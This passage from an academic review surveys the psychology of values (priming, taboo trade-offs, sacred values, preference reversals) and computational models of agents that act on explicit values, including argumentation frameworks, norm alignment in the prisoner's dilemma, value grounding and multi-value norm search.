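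Attempts to repeat priming experiments give further reason for doubt. The word search came from a 2001 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported that they had twice failed to reproduce Bargh's results with achievement words. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated a set of well-known experiments in 36 samples and found no reliable effect of priming people with money or with an American flag. In 2016, however, Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of priming with words and found an average effect on behaviour of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for goals that people valued, which agrees with Verplanken and Holland's finding about central values. Priming probably can influence what people do, but much less than Maio and colleagues' last experiment suggests. None of these projects tested whether priming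 a value weakens its opposite.

### Values with few arguments behind them

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people who are sure that equality matters may never have had to say why. If people had good arguments for their values, thinking about those arguments should leave the values unchanged. In the first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values then rated those values differently. In the second, this happened only when the experimenters had not supplied supporting arguments. The effect appeared again in a third experiment, across people with various characteristics. Among people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit the company, analysing reasons also made value ratings worse predictors of attitudes.

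This fits Miceli and Castelfranchi's theory that people can hold a value without knowing what it is good for. The results are harder to reconcile with Watson's view that people's values are what they would defend in a cool moment, because trying to defend a value seems to change it. But the results don't show that people lack values. A mother can be devoted to her son without having an argument for her devotion, and might be unsettled if she had to give one.

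Thinking about the reasons for a value also affects conduct. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) had people divide rewards between members of two arbitrary groups. Those who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality divided the rewards more equally than those who had only been primed with equality. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found that people who had worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. Someone who has just found reasons for a value may therefore act on it more consistently than someone who has always taken it for granted.

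How a value affects behaviour may also depend on the examples that people have in mind. Frost (2006), in *The Use of Social Values*, concludes from four experiments that a value influences behaviour through the concrete case to which people apply it, not through the abstract idea. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) found that thinking about a typical case of equality led to more egalitarian behaviour than thinking about an unusual one. If they are right, two people who both rank equality first may make different choices because one thinks of voting rights and the other of wages.

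### Reasoning when values conflict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed in 1986 that how carefully people think about a choice depends on how evenly matched their conflicting values are. If one value matters much more, they can save effort by playing down the weaker one. If both are important and roughly equal, playing one down is harder, and people are more likely to acknowledge that both sides have merit and look for a way to balance them. To test this "value pluralism model", Tetlock had students rank their values and write about policies that set two of them against each other, such as higher taxes to help the poor. Students who ranked both values high and close together gave more complex answers.

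This is some evidence that people hold more than one value, since a person who judged taxes only by prosperity would have nothing to weigh it against. But cleverness might lead some students both to write complex answers and to care about many things. The model also assumes that people are willing to weigh one value against another, and sometimes they are not.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, point out that people are offended, not only confused, when asked how much money their children or friendships are worth. Raz appealed to the same kind of indignation in his argument about companionship. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value "sacred" if a moral community treats it as infinitely important, so members may not trade it for ordinary goods. On their account, merely comparing the two damages a person's standing as a good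 parent or friend.

Between 1991 and 1994, researchers recruited 127 students from political groups on campus and asked them to judge two kinds of exchange. Routine exchanges included buying food and paying a cleaner. Taboo ones included buying votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. On an index of outrage from 1 to 7, the taboo exchanges averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. What students treated as sacred depended on their politics. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either kind of exchange, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones.

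Reading a list of taboo exchanges also made some students more eager to oppose them. When asked whether they would help a campaign against the sale of adoption rights, liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 if they hadn't yet read the list and 5.68 if they had. The averages for conservatives were 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the students felt tainted by the idea and wanted to reaffirm their values, but they acknowledge that the list may have made the threat seem more real.

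In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, or keep the money for better equipment and higher salaries. In the other he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and another boy, a choice that the researchers call tragic rather than taboo. Robert decides either quickly or after long thought. The table gives the average outrage at his decision on a scale from 1 to 7:

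| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny rather than the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Saves the money rather than Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny rather than the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy rather than Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants judged Robert more harshly for thinking at length when money was at stake, even if he eventually saved Johnny, but more favorably when he had to choose between two boys. They were evidently judging how he decided as well as what happened, which is hard to explain with a model that compares only states.

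These experiments measure what people think of someone else's choice. Participants can easily be outraged by an imaginary manager's decision because their own money isn't at stake. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's own choices may not live up to what their community says about sacred values.

### Offering people real money

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people money to renounce what they had said about themselves. They gave 43 adults 62 pairs of opposite statements, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are a Coke drinker" to statements about God or killing an innocent person, and asked them to choose one from each pair. For each answer, participants then named the lowest price between $1 and $100 at which they would sign the opposite statement, or refused to sell. Dice determined the offer, and if it was higher than the asking price,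 they sold the answer for the amount offered. They had no reason to exaggerate, since the asking price affected only whether they sold, not how much they received.

On average, participants were willing to sell 59% of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. Most either asked for a single dollar or refused. Berns and colleagues treated the answers a person refused to sell as sacred to that person. When 28 of the participants made the choices again 6 to 14 months later, they repeated 96% of their sacred answers. They said they had based 73% of their sacred answers on right and wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

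Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew they could sell anything. The statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. The first area was also more active when people chose by right and wrong, and earlier research had linked the second to recalling rules. Those they were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal areas associated with costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people recall sacred values as rules and do not calculate the consequences of breaking them.

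This conclusion depends on inferring people's thoughts from their brain activity, but the same area can be active for several reasons. The temporoparietal junction, for example, also responds when people think about what others believe. The results held when the researchers controlled for the length of the statements and how many associations they had, and the prefrontal result held when they left out statements about illegal acts. But these checks don't account for the many other differences between a statement about killing and one about Pepsi.

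A later study doesn't clearly support them either. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* scanned supporters of an Al Qaeda associate while they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. They were more willing to do so for sacred values than for others (6.61 versus 3.8 out of 7) and answered faster (4.7 versus 5.5 seconds). But the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the prefrontal area that Berns and colleagues found more active, was less active for sacred values. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a recent review, also warns against generalising from participants chosen for their extreme views.

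### Absolute priority or a very large weight

A man who refuses to sell his belief in God for $100 might refuse any sum, which would mean the belief has absolute (lexicographic) priority over money. Or he might give the belief a very large weight and sell it for a million dollars.

The auction doesn't distinguish between these. Each person's payment was the average over all the items, so an extra $100 for one of 62 answers would have added only about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because prices became rarer closer to the limit. But anyone who wanted $10,000 could only refuse, and so wouldn't appear among the prices. Signing also didn't commit anyone to doing what the statement described, so the price was for giving up one's consistency, not for a life.

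Small risks are a better test of whether people give life absolute priority over money. If someone does, no saving can justify even a tiny increase in the risk of death, so she should never drive across town for cheaper groceries. If she instead values a life at ten million dollars, she should accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for anything over ten dollars. People take such risks every day, which suggests that they give life a large but finite weight. They may still have an absolute rule against certain acts, such as selling a child. Such a rule doesn't require them to minimise every risk to children, so it is consistent with both refusing to sell a child and driving to save money. It also fits Berns and colleagues' interpretation of the scans better than either absolute priority or a finite weight does.

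Yet people often relax even these refusals. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with one when someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off. A defender of Robert could easily redescribe his choice as one between Johnny and other patients, rather than between Johnny and a million dollars, because better equipment also saves lives. Researchers can also test a refusal by addressing the objections behind it. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a commentary on this research, reports that about 90% of people in one set of studies opposed markets in organs and adoption, and that the researchers then asked why. A person who objects only that poor people would sell their organs out of desperation should accept a proposal that protects the poor.

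People who give a sacred value absolute priority can consistently accept a trade-off described as tragic, because that description puts something sacred on both sides, but not one described as routine, which still has only money on the other side. A large weight doesn't explain the change in people's answers either. The amount of money and the number of lives stay the same, so a person with fixed weights should give the same answer however the question is worded.

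### Whether people make up their preferences when asked

People may have no settled preference until someone asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that the form of a question can reverse people's rankings. Suppose one bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the safer of two such bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. When setting a price, people seem to give more weight to the amount they could win.

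Slovic found a similar effect with lives and money. In his 1988 study with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, participants compared two road safety programmes. The first would reduce yearly deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the second would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. Two-thirds chose the first, and so were prepared to spend about $614,000 for each additional life saved. Other participants saw the same figures without the first programme's cost, and stated the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% gave an answer implying that they would prefer the first programme at $55 million. Participants gave much more weight to lives when they chose between the programmes than when they filled in the missing cost.

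Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question rather than look up one they already have. *What's bad is easy* notes that the trade-offs Tetlock studied typically require people to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars. Some people may refuse to trade because they have never put a price on freedom and so have none to report. Tetlock would answer that difficulty doesn't explain why people are ashamed to make these trade-offs, since they also find it hard to compare apples with oranges but aren't ashamed to try.

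Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, similarly claims that a value's meaning depends on the context in which people consider it. For example, people who value loyalty and acceptance of authority trust government more when thinking about defence spending, but not when thinking about health care. Oyserman adds that values may influence people most through a society's rules and procedures, which shape choices even when no one has the value in mind.

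People who believe values are stable can accept much of this, because stable values can produce unstable preferences. The graduate preferred job A with weights of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for free time and 0.2 for usefulness. Suppose a conversation about burnout and good causes leaves her thinking only about free time and usefulness. With the same weights, A now gets 1.9, B gets 3.2 and C gets 3.3, so she prefers C. Her priorities haven't changed, though an observer might conclude that she has no real preferences. Steinert mentions a similar suggestion from Gregory Maio, that the importance of a value is more like a tendency with a range than a fixed point.

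This reply works for Oyserman's example, since defence and health care bring different things to mind. It works less well for the bets and the road programmes, where participants had the relevant considerations in front of them, and the form of the question seems to have changed how much weight they gave each one.

A researcher could test the two views by measuring people's priorities, waiting some months, and then giving them the same trade-offs in several forms and with different reminders. If people's answers depend on stable values, one set of weights for each person should predict nearly all of that person's answers, after allowing for what the person had in mind at the time, and the same reminder should affect people with different priorities differently. If people construct their preferences as they go, changing the form of the question should shift nearly everyone's answers in the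 same direction, and the earlier measurements should add little to the predictions. Verplanken and Holland's experiments support stable values, because the same reminder changed the choices only of people who already cared about the environment. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments support construction, although a person can choose between two bets without consulting anything as general as a value. The road programmes do involve values, but different people gave the two sets of answers, so the results can't show whether a person's earlier priorities would have predicted both.

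## Computer models of agents that act on explicit values

Someone who programs an agent to act on fairness has to decide what the program stores under that name, how it recognises a fair situation, and what it does when fairness conflicts with another value. Researchers have made these decisions in several ways since the early 2000s. With the resulting programs, they can work out exactly what an agent with certain values would choose and what a designer has to assume besides the values, but the programs are not evidence of how people think.

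### What values add to beliefs and desires

Many artificial agents follow the belief-desire-intention design, which grew out of Bratman's work on planning. Such an agent stores beliefs, which describe its situation, and desires, which are states it aims to bring about. It sets aside the desires it can't currently satisfy and commits to one of the others, which becomes its intention. For example, a delivery robot that desires both to recharge and to drop off a parcel might find the charger in use and form the intention to drop off the parcel.

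The programmer supplies an agent's desires, and the agent has no reason for having them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, point out that this also makes desires awkward to manage. An agent that wants to visit New Orleans but not live there should stop wanting to visit once it arrives, but it may want to visit again after leaving. A programmer who stores the desire has to keep deleting and restoring it.

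Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agents store values instead, and use them to work out which goals are worth pursuing in the present situation. In their example, a customer who enters a bar on a hot day could say that he wants to be happier, to quench his thirst, or to have a pint of lager. Happiness is the lasting value, quenching his thirst is a goal that serves it at the moment, and the lager is one way to achieve that goal. Once he has drunk it, the goal disappears, but he still values happiness.

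In this model, values apply to changes rather than states. Ending up with $100 promotes wealth for someone who had $50, but not for someone who had $200. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this design more economical than a list of desires and more plausible as an account of thought. It is clearly more economical, since one value can generate many desires, but they offer no evidence that people think this way.

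### Values that decide between arguments

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung represented a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument survives if the debate contains a successful reply to every attack on it. Bench-Capon added values in 2003. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, each argument promotes a value, and an attack succeeds only if the attacking argument's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks.

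Suppose a council is debating whether to put cameras in a park. Supporters argue that cameras would improve security, and opponents object that they would invade people's privacy. A resident who ranks security first will accept the case for cameras despite the objection, while a neighbour who ranks privacy first will reject it, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Bench-Capon proved that each ranking of values leads to exactly one acceptable set of arguments, provided that no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

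An agent also needs a way to produce arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give it a template: in these circumstances I should take this action, because it will lead to new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. They list seventeen questions that can challenge such an argument, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether another action would work as well, and whether this action would harm some other value.

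Value priorities alone don't determine which arguments win. Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine that Mary and Jane are each offered a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners in Britain. Both value money, their relationship and happiness, and both may rank happiness above money. But Jane goes because her happiness depends on success, while Mary stays because hers depends on living with her partner. Two people could therefore answer a values questionnaire identically and make opposite choices, much as people who valued tradition voted differently in Western and post-communist Europe.

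In another example, a worker works eight hours a day at a fixed hourly rate and can accept an extra hour. The worker values money and leisure, may want either as much as possible or just enough of each, and may rank either first, which gives eight types of worker. If all of them have enough of both, and still would after the extra hour, only three types accept it. If the employer then cuts the rate so far that the worker earns too little even with the extra hour, but still has enough leisure, seven of the eight types accept. The exception is the worker who wants as much as possible of both and ranks leisure first. In this model, most types would work longer for a lower rate because of their idea of "enough", not because their priorities changed.

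### Values that decide between plans

The steps in a plan may promote some values and harm others. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, describe a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It ranks safety first, then staying in good condition, then the neighbour's privacy. It can take a short cut through the neighbour's garden, which invades his privacy. It can take the proper path and cross the road away from the crosswalk, which is unsafe. Or it can take the path and use the crosswalk, but this means stepping in water, which is bad for a robot.

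The robot constructs an argument for a route based on each value the route promotes, and an objection based on each value it harms. The argument that the crosswalk route promotes safety defeats the objection about water because safety ranks higher. It also defeats the argument that the unsafe route respects privacy. The robot therefore uses the crosswalk, although its feet get wet.

If the robot ranked good condition above safety, these rules would leave an undefeated objection to every route, although the user still needs the medicine. The objection about water would defeat both arguments for the crosswalk route, the objection about safety would still defeat the only argument for the unsafe route, and there is no argument for the garden route. A designer would have to add a rule for choosing the least objectionable route, and that rule would have to compare a loss in one value with a loss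 in another.

*No Pizza for You* (2017), by Stephen Cranefield and colleagues, describes agents that choose between plans without using arguments. Sierra, Osman and colleagues explain in *Value alignment* (2021) that an agent of this kind has a desired level of satisfaction for each value. Its actions raise or lower the current levels, and it prefers the plan that best moves them toward the desired ones. For example, an agent that wants health and pleasure both at level 6 will choose salad over pizza if health is at 3 and pleasure is at 6. After a week of salads, health might be at 6 and pleasure at 3, and the agent will choose pizza.

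This design explains why someone with stable values might choose differently on Monday and Friday. But it makes values work like thirst, which grows when a person goes without water and fades when she drinks. That seems to fit pleasure but not honesty, since telling the truth for a week doesn't give anyone a reason to lie.

### Values as preferences between states

Sierra and colleagues, who first presented their model at a workshop in 2019, define a value by the preferences it produces. In their model, the world consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of transitions in which an action leads from one state to another. For example, receiving a salary leads from a state in which someone has some amount of money to one in which she has more.

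For each agent and each value, a function assigns a number from −1 to 1 to every pair of states. The number is positive if the agent prefers the second state when judging by that value alone, negative if the agent prefers the first, and 0 if the agent is indifferent. Someone who values equality between men and women might give 0.8 to a change from unequal to equal pay. The number should depend only on features relevant to the value, so a general rise in engineers' salaries should not affect it.

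Sierra and colleagues suggest combining an agent's values by averaging these numbers. A group's preference can also be the average over its members, and the result is the same whether the group averages over values or over people first. With other rules, the order can matter a great deal. Suppose Ann scores a new law 1 for security and −1 for privacy, and Bob does the reverse. If each of them goes by the lower of their two scores, both give the law −1, so the group's average is −1 and it is strongly opposed. If the group first averages their scores for each value, it gets 0 for both, so the lower score is 0 and the group is indifferent.

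The purpose of the model is to evaluate norms. A 20% income tax, for instance, changes the state to which receiving a salary leads. A path is a series of transitions, and the alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths that the norm allows:

alignment = (sum of the preferences for every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

There are usually too many paths to list, so a computer samples them at random. Every step counts equally, although Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that in reality some paths are more likely than others.

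They tried this out on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each cooperate or defect. Here the agents are called Alpha and Beta, and Alpha's payoff comes first:

| | Beta cooperates | Beta defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| Alpha defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whatever Beta does, Alpha earns 3 more by defecting, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played ten rounds under three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that took 3 from a payoff of 6, 5 from a payoff of 9, and nothing from a payoff of 0 or 3. One measure of equality was how much each round reduced the wealth gap between the agents, as a share of the richer agent's wealth. By this measure, the progressive tax was best aligned with equality whenever one agent always made the same move and the other moved at random. The flat tax did no better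 than no tax, because taking the same share from both agents leaves their relative wealth unchanged.

However, the progressive tax leaves each agent with 3 after mutual cooperation, the same as after mutual defection, so the norm that best serves equality removes the benefit of cooperating. The equality measure also scores only changes in the gap, so the intermediate steps cancel out. A society that passes through extreme inequality but ends up equal therefore scores as well as one that was equal throughout.

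### Equality and gain in a repeated dilemma

Montes and Sierra used the same payoffs and ten rounds, but scored equality by the state each round leads to. If the agents' total earnings so far are x and y, the preference is 1 − 2|x − y|/(x + y). This is 1 when they have earned the same amount and −1 when one has earned everything. For personal gain, payoffs of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in a round score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

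They then looked for what they call alignment equilibria, which adapt an idea from game theory. A pair of strategies is an alignment equilibrium if neither agent could raise its own average preference by changing only its own strategy. They considered two cases. In one, both agents cooperate at random with fixed probabilities. In the other, only Beta does this, and Alpha reacts to the previous round by copying Beta's last move ("tit-for-tat"), by cooperating unless both defected, or by defecting unless both cooperated. These are the equilibria they report, leaving aside Alpha's first move when it reacts, which is random:

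| Alpha's value | Beta's value | Both act at random | Alpha reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | both cooperate equally often | both cooperate |
| Gain | Gain | both defect | both defect |
| Gain | Equality | both defect | both defect |
| Equality | Gain | both defect | both cooperate |

When both agents act at random, one agent that cares only about gain is enough to prevent cooperation. It always defects, and an agent that cares about equality then has to defect too, because cooperating would leave it poorer than its partner. Both agents get the highest possible score for equality, even though each earns 3 a round instead of 6.

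The last row is more encouraging because even a selfish Beta cooperates if Alpha values equality and copies Beta's moves. In nearly every round, Beta earns 6 if it always cooperates and 3 if it always defects. Montes and Sierra report that this also works if Alpha cooperates unless both defected in the previous round. That can't be right, because once Alpha has started to cooperate, Beta can earn 9 in every round by defecting.

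The claim that two agents who value equality are in equilibrium whenever they cooperate equally often is also not quite right. Suppose Beta cooperates 90% of the time. If Alpha does the same, there is an 18% chance that the payoffs in a given round are unequal, but if Alpha always cooperates, the chance is 10%. Over ten rounds, Alpha's average preference for equality is about 0.78 if it matches Beta and 0.83 if it always cooperates, so it has a reason to change. Matching would be better in a much longer game, because the inequalities would largely cancel out. The other results in the table don't depend on this, since two agents who always cooperate, or always defect, are in equilibrium however long they play.

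### Two values in one agent

Although Montes and Sierra write that agents very rarely have a single value, each of their agents acts on only one. What would happen if an agent cared about both equality and gain? Their paper does not include this calculation, but it is simple for a single round. Give equality a weight of w and gain a weight of 1 − w:

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Equality | Gain | Weighted total |
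|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 1/3 | w + (1 − w)/3 |
| defect | cooperate | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2w |
| cooperate | defect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| defect | defect | 1 | −1/3 | w − (1 − w)/3 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when w + (1 − w)/3 ≥ 1 − 2w, that is, when w ≥ 1/4. An agent can therefore care three times as much about gain as about equality and still have no reason to exploit a cooperative partner. If the partner defects, defecting is better for any weights, because cooperating gets the lowest possible score on both values.

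An agent that gives equality more than a quarter of the weight should do whatever it expects its partner to do. It should cooperate if the probability that its partner will cooperate is at least 1/3 + 1/(6w), where w is the weight on equality. With equal weights, this minimum is two thirds. Even an agent that cares only about equality needs a probability of at least one half. Two such agents may both defect because neither trusts the other, so an observer who saw them defect could not conclude that they were selfish.

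Like the graduate's weights, the 1/4 threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If the four payoffs scored −1/2, −1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, cooperating with a cooperator would be at least as good as defecting when w is 1/7 or more. Nothing about money or equality shows which scale is right. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that judging values by their consequences eventually commits them to commensurable values. A designer can decide to build an agent this way, but that decision doesn't answer Berlin or Raz, who denied that people's values share a scale.

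Atkinson and Bench-Capon also studied the dilemma, but with concern for the partner's money in place of equality. In their version mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. They count only gains and losses relative to 1, the amount an agent can guarantee itself by defecting. An agent that values its partner's money half as much as its own then scores as follows:

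| Agent's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 | −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 |
| defect | 4 − ½ × 1 = 3.5 | 0 |

This agent should cooperate if the probability that its partner will cooperate is *below* two thirds. When it cooperates with a defector, it loses only 1 and the partner gains 4. An agent that values equality should instead cooperate only with partners it trusts. A questionnaire might count both values as concern for others. If the first agent would also feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator, and counts this as a loss of 1, it should cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

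### From a word to a measurement

A program can't act on a value such as equality until someone grounds the value by linking it to something the program can observe. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Montes, Osman and colleagues ground a value in a goal that depends on the context. Gender equality might mean equal pay and promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. The designer thus supplies the goal that, according to Miceli and Castelfranchi, a value lacks.

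Such a goal can be satisfied to different degrees. An agent could measure economic equality by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Montes and colleagues represent the importance of a value by a threshold for its goal. An agent that cares a lot about equality might act when the index rises above 0.2, and one that cares little only when it rises above 0.6.

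Like the graduate who set minimum scores for her jobs, such an agent needs another rule for when it can't meet every threshold. For example, a tax reform might raise equality to its threshold but push security below its own. Montes and colleagues haven't built an agent to test their proposal.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent a value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram with the general value at the top, more specific interpretations below it, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. Their main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should ask for much more help than she offered. In another group, where volunteers supported older people, the older people were expected to ask for help without offering any, so fairness meant that the volunteers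 shared the work evenly.

Each item in the taxonomy has an importance from −1 to 1, which can change with the context. The volunteers gave 0 to balanced giving and taking, and 0.9 to an even workload. The importance of a general item is an average of the importances of the items directly below it. Osman and d'Inverno propose a simple average, so adding an item can lower the importance of the one above it even though nobody cares less about anything than before. For example, if the only interpretation of fairness has an importance of 0.9 and someone adds another with 0.3, the importance of fairness drops to 0.6.

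The program scores how well a community lives up to a value by multiplying the importance of each property by how far the community satisfies it, then averaging the results. Suppose balanced giving and taking has an importance of 1 and is half satisfied, and an even workload has an importance of 0.5 and is 90% satisfied. The community scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.475, out of a maximum of 0.75 for satisfying both properties completely.

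The same example shows how much depends on the grounding. Osman and d'Inverno say that fair members don't ask for more help than they offer, but their formula divides requests by offers and requires the result to be greater than 1, so a group whose members constantly ask and rarely offer would score highly. A human reader who knows roughly what fairness is can see that the fraction is upside down, but the program has only the formula to go by.

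Osman and d'Inverno prefer to get values from the people affected. For example, three doctors at a Barcelona hospital agreed that justice came first there, followed by avoiding harm, respect for patients' autonomy, and doing good. Engineers still have to turn such words into properties a program can check, unless the program can learn them from data.

### Values without a common scale

In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) represents an agent's values without numbers, as statements that are true or false in each state. The agent considers one state at least as good as another if the first satisfies every value that the second satisfies. If each state satisfies a value that the other doesn't, the agent can't compare them. This is a version of the cautious rule that gave the graduate no preference among her three jobs.

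In Lorini's example, an obstacle blocks the battery charger that two robots share. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other, and letting the other robot clear the obstacle alone counts as exploitation. If a robot does nothing, either the charger stays blocked or the other robot does all the work, so one of its values goes unsatisfied. It can satisfy both only by helping to remove the obstacle. Lorini proves that helping is the only rational choice for each robot, without assuming anything about how much a charged battery is worth.

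The proof works because the robots can satisfy all their values at once. When they can't, the logic often can't rank the possible states. Suppose a robot at first values only a charged battery. It prefers being charged after exploiting the other robot to being uncharged without having exploited it. If it then also comes to value not exploiting others, it can no longer compare these two states. As with the graduate's jobs, the more values the agent has, the more often it can't compare its options.

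Lorini suggests that a later version could count how many values each state satisfies. The agent could then compare any two states, but only because every value would count equally. A designer can therefore do without a common scale if the agent's values seldom conflict, or if it is acceptable for the agent to have no preference in many cases.

Lorini also shows that valuing two things separately differs from valuing them together. Mary thinks it would be good to invite Ann to her party and good to invite Bob. She doesn't think it would be good to invite both, because they have just split up and would embarrass the other guests. A weighted sum that gave each invitation its own score would get this wrong, just as Pollock's would with ice cream and pickles.

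### Searching for norms that serve several values

Designers can also use explicit values to choose the rules of a whole system. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) simulate 200 agents who pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The norms set the tax rate for each fifth of the population, the division of the fund, the chance of catching evaders and their fine. The program starts with random norms, keeps those that score best on value alignment, combines them and repeats, a method that imitates natural selection.

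Montes and Sierra measure equality by the Gini index and fairness by the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. Both scores run from −1 to 1. The program combines them by multiplication, and makes the result negative if both scores are negative. When two pairs of positive scores have the same average, the more balanced pair gives the higher result. For example, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09.

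The rule fails when one score is negative. If equality is −0.5 and fairness is 0.2, the combined score is −0.1. If fairness then rises to 0.8 and equality stays the same, the combined score falls to −0.4. The program would therefore count an improvement in fairness as a loss in a very unequal society. Taking the lower of the two scores would also reward balance and would never have this effect.

Montes and Sierra see the designer's complete control over what each value means as an advantage. This makes the system predictable, but the result is only as good as the grounding. Fairness in the tax model means that evaders become poor, and in uHelp it means balanced giving and taking or an even workload. A norm that scores perfectly for fairness in one system may be irrelevant to fairness in the other.

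Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, search for norms that promote several values at once, both for the system and for agents who differ from one another. They tested several evolutionary methods on toy tax scenarios with two and five values. Such methods can keep a range of solutions, each better by some values and worse by others, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one value to trade for another before the search begins, though someone still has to pick one solution at the end. Riad and colleagues found that the choice of method affected the solution, and they stress that people who set priorities need to understand how the values are related.

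### Comparing the models with people

Nearly all these examples show what follows from a design and do not test claims about people. Atkinson and Bench-Capon come closest to a psychological test by comparing their model with experiments on the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the first player would offer as little as possible and the second would accept. But a review of 37 papers found that people offered 40% of the money on average and rejected 16% of offers.

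In small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. People tended to offer more where they cooperated outside the family or often traded in markets. The highest average came from the whale hunters of Lamalera, who go to sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave their agents different weights to match these ways of life. For a cooperative society, they gave generosity a weight of 1 and the agent's own money 0.3. For a trading society, they gave the weight of 1 to keeping the other player content. In both cases the best offer was half. An agent that valued only its own money did best with a low offer. These results broadly match the experiments, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon already knew the experimental results when they chose the weights, and they describe the comparison as preliminary. Two different sets of values also led to the same offer,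 so the offer can't show which set a person has.

A player can make a generous offer without having generous values. Suppose a player who cares only about money has $100 to divide and thinks that an offer of $20 has an even chance of being accepted, while an offer of $50 is sure to be. The low offer would earn her $40 on average and the equal one $50, so she should offer half. As a better test of the model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest measuring people's values with a questionnaire and then checking whether the model predicts what they do in the game. Researchers could separate generosity from caution by having the same people also play the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse.

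## Inferring value priorities from choices by people and language models

An observer can also infer someone's value priorities from their choices. If the observer already knows how well each option satisfies each value, the task is to find weights for the values that give the chosen options higher totals than the rejected ones.

Suppose a traveller, Ann, values speed and economy, with weights that sum to 1, and an observer scores each train from 0 to 9 on both. Ann takes a train that scores 8 for speed and 4 for economy instead of one that scores 5 and 6, which fits any weight on speed above 0.4. On another day she takes a train that scores 4 and 7 instead of one that scores 6 and 2, which fits any weight on speed below 0.71. Weights on speed of 0.45 and 0.65 both explain her choices, but economy matters more to her under the first and speed under the second. Further choices can narrow the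 range, but only if they involve suitable trade-offs. If she chooses a train that is both faster and cheaper than the alternative, the observer learns nothing about her weights.

### When a different meaning looks like a different priority

Now suppose that Ann and her neighbour Ben both give speed and economy equal weight. Ann takes the first train, which has a total of 6 against 5.5 for the second. Ben counts waiting on the platform as part of the journey. The first train runs less often, so he gives it only 6 for speed, which lowers its total to 5, and he takes the second. An observer who scores speed from the timetable will wrongly conclude that Ben's weight on speed is below 0.4 and that he cares less about speed than Ann does, when they differ only in what they count as speed.

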